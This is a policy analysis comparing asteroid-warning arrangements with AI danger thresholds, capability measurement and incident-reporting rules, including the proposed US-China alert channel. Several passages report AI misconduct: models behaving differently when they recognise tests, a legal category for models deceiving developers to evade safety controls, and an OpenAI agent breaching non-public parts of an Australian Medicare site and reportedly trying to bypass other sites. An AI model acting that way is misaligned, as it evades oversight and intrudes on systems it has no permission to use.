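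According to Johnson, the legal working group concluded that international law allows and requires a state to try to defend its own people, but does not oblige it to give other states any particular kind or amount of help. Even the duty to warn is uncertain. The closest precedent is a 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice found that a state should have told foreign ships about a minefield in its waters. Johnson thinks applying this to asteroids is a stretch. He wants states to adopt an explicit duty to warn, preferably through the UN General Assembly.

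### A proposed agreement

Kendal and colleagues describe what the public saw in early 2025 as "the activation of a plan to make a plan". They think SMPAG's advice needs stronger backing, and propose an agreement that would make some duties and prohibitions legally enforceable and leave other decisions to case-by-case negotiation under guidelines settled beforehand. States could join, as could companies and individuals with useful technology.

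Some of the proposed guidelines would change current arrangements considerably. The regions most directly threatened would have a right to request and receive help. States that cannot launch spacecraft would be represented in the planning groups, and both civilian and military bodies would oversee technology that could also be used as a weapon.

The proposal is weakest on who decides. It leaves the membership open and has no voting rule, so a dispute over which way to push an asteroid could end in the same deadlock as before. An enforceable right to help would also demand a lot from the few countries that would have to provide it. They joined SMPAG on the understanding that it would never oblige them to do anything. A narrower agreement, covering consultation with countries in the corridor and compensation if a mission fails, might have a better chance.

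### What officials did in the 2024 exercise

About 95 people took part in the two-day exercise in Maryland, in person or online. It was the fifth in a US series and the first to include international participants. The imaginary asteroid had a 72 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2038 and was somewhere between 60 and 800 metres across. An impact could affect anywhere from nobody to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000.

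By the end of the first day, participants had prepared three courses of action for senior officials:

- wait for new telescope observations in seven months
- start work on a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, for $200 million to $400 million
- start work on a larger spacecraft to stay with it, for $800 million to $1 billion, with the option of adding deflection equipment later

Nobody opposed a mission to study the asteroid, but the senior US officials thought Congress was unlikely to pay for one until the chance of impact reached 100 percent. One participant wrote afterwards of having a clear preference, but expected that "Congress will tell us to wait."

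The exercise's own figures make waiting hard to defend. A 72 percent chance of affecting an average of 270,000 people gives an expected total of more than 190,000. The cheaper mission would have cost at most about $2,000 for each of them, and officials would have learned from it how large the asteroid was and how hard to push it. The prediction was a guess about Congress, but it came from people whose agencies depend on Congress for money.

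NASA's report on the exercise lists 13 gaps, several of which concern the decision. Some participants had thought SMPAG would choose the mission. Existing American and SMPAG guidance sets out when to start considering missions but gives no adequate method for choosing one. A Space Command participant suggested first agreeing on a tolerable level of risk, then working out which missions would achieve it. A NASA participant said planetary defense had not tried this approach before.

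Participants also wanted to know the last date on which they could choose each option. Their timelines showed launch and arrival dates, but not when officials would have to approve the money. NASA recommended working out these decision dates and their costs in advance. This would be fairly cheap, and it would let officials see which options they were giving up by waiting.

### What SMPAG did in the 2025 exercise

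SMPAG had its own practice run before the Planetary Defense Conference in South Africa in May 2025. NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise* describes an imaginary warning that IAWN issued on 1 August 2024 about an asteroid, most likely 90 to 160 metres across, with a 1.6 percent chance of hitting Earth in April 2041. The probability of impact then had an 88 percent chance of falling below 1 percent by December. The organizers chose one of the less likely paths, in which the probability rose to 18 percent by October.

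SMPAG met weekly and delivered five recommendations on 29 October, about three months after the warning. It advised governments to begin designing a fast flyby mission and to consider diverting a spacecraft already in flight to take an early look. It also advised them to begin designing a mission to stay with the asteroid, whether or not the flyby went ahead. Finally, it recommended early design work on kinetic impactors and ion beams, and asked several members to run independent simulations of whether an impact could break the asteroid apart.

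Three months is quick for a group that works by consensus, and the advice kept many options open. But the recommendations covered only design work, studies and possible changes to an existing mission, so no government had to commit to a deflection. None of the deflection missions SMPAG wanted designed was nuclear. Members would find it harder to agree if they had to choose a single method, or a direction in which to push the asteroid.

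Governments in the scenario would also have had a long wait for certainty. Astronomers could not have been certain of an impact before September 2025, more than a year after the warning. Without a space mission, they could not have predicted the impact location to within 100 kilometres until 2039, two years before the asteroid hit. By then, a government that had waited to learn whether its own territory was in danger would probably have had no options left except a nuclear device or evacuation.

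The corridor in this exercise ran through Eastern Europe and the whole length of Africa. In January 2024, none of SMPAG's 19 members was African. The African countries in the corridor would have had to rely on COPUOS, or on a friendly SMPAG member, to argue their case while other governments decided what to do.

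## Can dangerous AI capabilities be given thresholds like those for asteroids?

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) has to warn governments about any asteroid over 10 metres across that has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. Leading AI companies have also published danger thresholds at which they will act, but they describe most of these in words rather than numbers, and each company decides for itself whether its models have reached them.

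### What the thresholds say

Three of the leading developers have set out their thresholds: Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattack, and Google has a tentative one for manipulating people on a large scale. Anthropic and Google each include a level at which a model might undermine the people overseeing it.

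The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead uses computing effort, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice under the Act leaves companies to define their own levels of danger. In May, OpenAI (2026) applied the relevant parts of its existing framework to the EU code and to a Californian law.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | Who judges | What follows |
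|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, tighter security |
| OpenAI | AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Safeguards during development, not only before release |
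| Google | AI that gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | An internal governance body | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer counts; the European Commission can add or exempt models | The developer must test the model and reduce its risks |

Two careful people could test the same model, agree on every result, and still disagree about whether its help was "significant" or the systems it broke into were "many". Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests would settle the matter. Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version of Google's framework an improvement but criticizes its reliance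 on internal judgment.

OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level in the table. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further steps, including a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the largest planned run of that kind. The company took these steps partly because of a separate security incident.

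"Cannot rule out" is a much lower threshold than a 1 percent chance. NASA's monitoring program finds many possible impacts that it cannot rule out, some with chances below one in a million, and nobody warns governments about those. Astronomers can ignore these cases because they can calculate how unlikely an impact is. A company that can't estimate how likely its model is to be dangerous has to choose between acting on suspicion and waiting for proof. Acting on suspicion seems better for a model that may be able to break into critical systems, but requiring companies to notify every government of such suspicions could produce a great many warnings.

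### When rivals have the same ability

A company's response to a model crossing a threshold can depend on its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google may also judge that a release adds little risk if comparable models with weak safeguards are already public.

Anthropic has moved in this direction too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

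That is a reasonable worry, but a company's response can then weaken as a dangerous ability spreads. The Palermo scale has a similar property, since a high background risk makes any single asteroid look unimportant. SMPAG did not set its warning threshold relative to background risk, and an AI warning system shouldn't either. A government needs to know that models can now do something dangerous, whether one company has such a model or five do. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models, and a warning should contain that same judgement.

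### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to a numerical test. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined yearly gain of 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

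METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's best estimate is right at the threshold in Anthropic's policy, and the range extends well above and below it, though METR's baseline may differ from the policy's.

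The asteroid 2024 YR4 was also close to a threshold in late January 2025, but new measurements settled the question within days, and anyone could download them. In contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster.

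METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. This arrangement is more like the confidential reviews astronomers tried around 2000 than the open checking that replaced them, because a second team saw the evidence but a third team cannot repeat the analysis.

Anthropic's policy requires a fuller outside review when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information. The reviewers would see nearly everything and have 30 days to comment publicly. However, Anthropic's officers and governing bodies decide whether those conditions are met, so the company can influence when the review happens as well as what evidence exists for it.

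### Looking for a shared unit

Companies could not apply a common numerical threshold unless they all measured the same thing in the same way. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one fragment, or token, at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss over N tokens is

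L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss at the time of GPT-3.5 as about 0.99. That is a perplexity of 2.7, so on average the model was about as unsure as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. Once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics.

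In a proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass them until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

A useful warning would need both a number and a known danger that the number corresponds to. A limit such as a loss of 0.70 would be precise, but a government would not know what to prepare for when a model reached it. The description "can help a novice make a biological weapon" identifies a danger but includes no number.

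Perplexity is also not yet a shared unit. Each company measures it on its own private code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model then appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, although it is no better than the first.

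This problem has a fairly simple technical solution. An outside body could test every company's models on the same collection of text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The text would have to stay secret because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well. Companies would also have to let the outside body test unreleased models.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, raised a more difficult problem in a reply on 4 December. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan argued that if companies limited only that stage, they would expand reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief reports his example of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A threshold on perplexity alone would treat them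 as the same because both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

### Computing power as a proxy

The EU's threshold has a shared unit, since companies can count arithmetic operations in the same way. But the concern is capability, and the number of operations is only a proxy for it, much as brightness is a proxy for an asteroid's size.

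Both proxies leave out an important factor. An asteroid's brightness depends on how reflective it is as well as its size, and an AI model's capability depends on how efficiently the developer used computing power as well as how much they used.

The error in estimates of asteroid size is large but stable. When nobody knows how reflective an asteroid is, its diameter is uncertain by a factor of about 2.2. The same should be true of an asteroid that astronomers discover in 2040, because the reflectivity of asteroids is not changing.

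But AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. If efficiency improves threefold each year, as in Anthropic's example, models below a fixed limit will soon be as capable as those it originally covered.

| Years since lawmakers set the limit | Operations needed to match a model that was at the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |

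If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, then after three years a company could match the models that worried lawmakers with one twenty-seventh of the computing power, far below the limit. The threefold rate is only an illustration, but with any steady improvement, the limit would miss more and more capable models over time.

Lawmakers could lower the limit every year, but they would need to know how quickly efficiency was improving, and that pace can change. Suppose the pace of progress doubled, so that one year brought an 81-fold gain, equal to two years of 9-fold gains, while computing power still grew only threefold a year. Efficiency would then have to improve 27-fold in a year, and the limit would become as outdated in one year as it previously did in three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes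 a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

Computing power remains useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so a threshold can trigger tests before anyone knows what the model can do. SMPAG uses brightness values in a similar way when an asteroid's size is unknown. However, anyone with a telescope can measure brightness, while regulators mostly depend on the developer to report how many operations training used.

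### Why a 1 percent rule would not work

An asteroid's impact probability has a definite meaning because gravity determines where the asteroid will go, and astronomers can compare that probability with a measured rate of past impacts. A warning does not change the asteroid's path unless someone sends a spacecraft to deflect it.

Harm from an AI model depends on what people do. For deliberate misuse, the probability over the next year could be written as

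P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(model helps enough) × P(defences fail)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Capability evaluations give information about the second term. The first depends on who has access to the model and what they want, and the third on how well potential victims protect themselves. Publishing a warning can change both, by persuading companies to repair their software or by giving criminals ideas.

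Experts could still estimate the total, which might help with planning. But three groups of experts all saying "1 percent" would be less reassuring than three centres calculating it from hundreds of measurements. There are also too few past disasters to check whether events the experts call 1 percent likely happen about 1 percent of the time.

Google's cyber threshold has this problem. It uses "expected harm", a term from probability theory for the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. The threshold gives no figures for the amounts or the probabilities, so assessors cannot do the calculation.

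### Why further tests rarely bring an all-clear

The 1 percent threshold for asteroids is tolerable because further observations should clear nearly all the objects that reach it.

Further testing is more likely to raise an estimate of what a model can do than to lower it, because a success is stronger evidence than a failure. OpenAI first reported that it could not rule out a critical level of ability in Astra, and eleven days later it still described that level as possible. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

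Estimates of a model's ability sometimes fall. Testers may discover that the model found the answers to a test online, or that the computers it broke into were much easier targets than real ones. More often, the danger falls while the model's ability stays the same, because defenders have fixed the flaws it could exploit. An AI all-clear would therefore usually have to be about defences. Without all-clears, warnings would accumulate, and governments would have trouble telling which still mattered.

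This is a reason to set a higher threshold for AI warnings than a literal translation of the asteroid rule would suggest, and to give each warning a review date so that someone has to check whether defences have caught up.

### Grading Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme named Project Glasswing. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so it does not grade the ability that caused the most concern.

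Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

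Governments could understand "months ahead of the trend" as a unit, and anyone with the test scores can check the calculation. But the measure is relative, like a Palermo score, so a model exactly on the trend would score zero even if the trend had just reached the ability to shut down a power grid. A government would need to know both how dangerous the new ability was and how much sooner than expected it had arrived.

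Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because no available test was hard enough to measure this. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of credits for using the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws partly because they were searching much harder. In curl, one of the most thoroughly checked pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

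Part of the dispute came from measurement problems. Testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one really was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored near the maximum on several tests, which hid the difference between them. A warning about an AI model would therefore need to name the exact version, and evaluators would need to keep making harder tests. Astronomers have no equivalent problem, since an asteroid changes little while they observe it.

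Epoch AI did its own calculation, but many of the scores it used came from AI companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, provided more independent evidence by running its own tests on the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed every stage of one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which is probably what a government would most want to know.

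Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, about nine weeks after the announcement. Astronomers took about as long to rule out a 2032 impact after discovering the asteroid 2024 YR4. But by the time the review appeared, Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. A two-month grading process may be too slow to provide a warning, even if it is thorough enough to settle an argument.

### Danger scales for AI

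Two proposals borrow directly from the Torino scale. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger published a scale for catastrophic risks with six colours, from white to purple. If experts know a risk's probability over the next 100 years, that probability determines its colour. Otherwise, the colour depends on how much preventive action the risk requires. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI as red, nuclear war and synthetic biology as orange, natural pandemics as yellow, and asteroids as green.

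They argue that people can often agree on what to do about a risk without agreeing on its probability. Two officials might disagree about whether an AI model has a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of contributing to a disaster, but still both want hospitals to update their software that week.

But the scale is defined by the response a risk needs. A red rating therefore records experts' judgment that a risk needs urgent action, and it is not further evidence for that judgment. The scale also grades whole categories of risk, so rating AI red in 2018 could not help anyone decide whether a particular model in 2026 deserved a warning.

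The physicist Tommaso Dorigo kept closer to the original in an article for Science 2.0. He proposed rating each AI threat by likelihood, in five bands, and severity, in three levels, then combining the two into an index from 0 to 10. His examples ranged from stock market disruption to a superintelligent system whose goals conflict with humanity's.

Any existential threat scores 10 on this index if its probability is above 1 in 10,000, and 9 if it is lower. A threat whose probability rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 would therefore stay at 10. The Torino scale reserves level 10 for a certain collision, so its rating can still rise as a collision becomes more likely.

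Dorigo calls his likelihoods arbitrary and does not think anyone should use the scores to make decisions. He mainly wants to give people something specific to disagree about, and the index could do that. A warning system needs more, because officials who receive a grade have to know what evidence would raise or lower it.

### Warning before the dangerous level

A more practical proposal is to set the warning threshold below the dangerous level of capability. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement that Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on at a 2024 meeting in Venice. They had already proposed red lines, such as AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice they added early-warning thresholds to indicate when a model might be close to crossing a red line.

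Models below the early-warning level would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded that level, its developer would have to make a much stronger case that it was safe, and states could require independent experts to approve that case before training continued. Google similarly sets internal "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches them.

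How far below the dangerous level the warning should come depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure that can serve as an example is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the longest horizon at 27 hours on a set of mostly software tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

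Suppose governments decided that a horizon of 108 hours was dangerous and asked for a warning two doublings earlier. One doubling below 108 is 54, and two is 27, so the warning would be due now. The time left would be

2 doublings × 3.6 months = 7.2 months

The 108-hour level is invented, and a long time horizon is not itself a dangerous ability. But the same calculation works for any measure that grows at a steady percentage rate.

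The same rule would have given much more warning a few years ago. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as one doubling every 7 months, which would have provided 14 months. To get 14 months at the current pace, governments would need a warning almost four doublings ahead, when the horizon was about 7 hours. A year's notice would require a warning when the horizon was about a tenth of the dangerous level.

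These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, METR's estimates are for public models, and companies often have stronger unreleased ones, so the real margin could already be smaller. Second, evaluators could underestimate a model's horizon. If they underestimated it by half, a warning that should have come two doublings early would come only one doubling early, with 3.6 months left.

The pace is also hard to predict. When the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would lengthen again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure showed no slowdown. It would therefore be safer to fix the amount of notice in months, based on how long governments need to respond, and recalculate the warning level whenever the pace changes. Google's framework already allows the company to adjust its alert thresholds for this reason. A shared system would need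 someone other than the developer to recalculate the level, since each adjustment could bring forward a warning about the developer's own model.

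## Who is told today when an AI system proves dangerous?

Asteroid warnings go to all 193 UN member states, but there is no comparable system for warnings about dangerous AI. Rules in California and the European Union, and soon in New York, may require a developer to tell officials if its model causes serious harm, but none of them requires anyone to tell other governments that might be affected. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for alerting each other. By mid-November they had not said publicly how it would work.

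### What developers must report

Three laws create most of the duties. The fourth row of the table is a voluntary American arrangement.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |
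| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| US framework of June 2026 | A developer chooses to show the government a new model | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies |

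The triggers matter more than the deadlines, because an incident that falls outside the definition has no deadline at all. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means roughly that one event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
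- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, summarizes California's law as covering theft of model weights and loss of control. However, the law covers them only if someone is hurt. If thieves stole a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report it to California until they had used it to injure someone, which is much too late for a warning.

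The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines that vary by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

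These duties all cover events that have already happened. The law requires less reporting on what a model can do. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and signatories of the code also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of release.

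The American framework, based on an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies to unreleased models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a classified process for deciding which models the framework covers. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the order rules out any compulsory licence. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work.

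GCSP presents this as a template for testing dangerous models before release. But Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing directly, and they could not tell whether it would connect to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already has testing agreements with the main American developers. If the two run separately, the first agencies to see a model may not be the ones best able to judge it.

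Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This carries out a voluntary accord they reached with the White House in September. Auditors may find problems that a company missed, but their findings will help other governments only if someone is required to share them.

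Of these arrangements, only the EU's is designed to reach several governments, because the AI Office works on behalf of 27 countries. California may forward incident reports to the federal government, but SB 53 does not provide for sending them abroad. GCSP sees the similar rules appearing in different countries as a sign that the major powers are starting to agree. They may agree on what they fear, but even with similar reporting duties in every country, each government still learns mainly about incidents at home.

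### What would Australia have been told?

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

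The reporting laws would probably not have helped. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would apply only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a minor breach in Australia probably would not qualify, and even if it did, OpenAI would have reported it to Brussels rather than Canberra.

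GCSP suggests a broader definition of a reportable incident, which includes "behaviours outside intended limits", and a reporting window of about 72 hours. This definition would have covered the Medicare breach. Taken literally, it would also cover a chatbot that ignores a formatting instruction, so regulators would need a test of seriousness. They could require a report whenever a model enters a computer system that its developer had no permission to use, even if it does no damage.

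Suppose OpenAI had used the six fields on IAWN's asteroid notice to warn Australia. Based on public accounts of the breach, they would be filled in as follows.

| Field on the asteroid notice | Entry for the Medicare breach | Can it be completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact probability | 100%, since it had already happened | Yes, but it tells the reader nothing |
| Date of potential impact | June 2026 | Yes |
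| Risk corridor | Non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service | Only for the known victim |
| Size | None | No, because there is no agreed scale |
| Expected damage | No evidence of access to individual records | Yes, but on OpenAI's word |
| When new information will come | None | Not without a schedule for the investigation |

The first field would be more useful if it covered a different question, such as how likely it is that the same model had broken into other systems. That question is also relevant to the risk corridor. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) links to a report that the agent had already tried to bypass other websites. The owners of those websites would have wanted a warning as much as Australia did, and they might have been in any country.

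An entry for size might record how capable the model was or how difficult the break-in. Guessing a weak password and discovering an unknown flaw in well-defended software can have the same immediate result, but the second is much more worrying for everyone else. As with capability thresholds, evaluators would first have to agree on a scale.

The damage field depends only partly on the developer, because Australia runs the website and its own access records might show what the model did there. An AI incident is therefore more like an asteroid than a capability evaluation is, since someone outside the company may have independent evidence. But many organizations delete access records after a few weeks or months, so a victim who is warned late may be unable to check the developer's account.

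The last field is the easiest to fix. Astronomers know when an asteroid will next be visible. An investigation has no such timetable, but a rule can set one. The EU code already asks signatories to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved.

A form for AI would need entries that the asteroid notice lacks. Recipients need to know whether the model is still running and could do the same thing again. They also need the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses it came from, so they can search their own records.

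It should also give two dates, one for when the incident happened and one for when the developer noticed. The breach happened in June and Australia heard about it in September, so at least 63 days passed, counting from 30 June to 1 September. In 2025, IAWN warned the UN three days after the threshold for a warning was met. But reporting deadlines generally run from discovery, so even a short one doesn't reduce the time a developer takes to notice a breach. A developer that noticed this one on 30 August and reported it on 1 September would have met even a 72-hour limit. Discovery can be slow because a model in training can take far more actions than people could ever read, and a developer may find an intrusion only when it goes back through its logs for another reason.

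### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have gone furthest towards an alert system between governments, though they have put little of it into practice so far. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led on the proposal at a meeting with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington.

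Both governments announced an agreement at the end of that visit but described it slightly differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released late on 25 September, describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The Americans expected the next round of talks "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence bulletin, also refers only to AI, not superintelligence.

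"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be harmless among diplomats who know the background. But most people in the field use the word for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. An official who receives an urgent notice of an "SI incident" should not have to work out which meaning the sender intended.

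Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent what he called "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes his description of the channel: either country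 could promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

The last three words mean that each government would report only on its own country's models, so China would have no reason to use the channel to tell Washington what an American model had done in China. It is also uncertain who would report a model that criminals had stolen and were running in a third country.

Bessent gave no date for the channel to open and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As of 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The only indication of a response time was the word "promptly". EconoTimes also noted that China's public summary did not include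 the testing and human-oversight work that Bessent had listed.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the meeting as warm, although the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. But he added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

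The most specific result was the leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it on 20 November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account of the meeting, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

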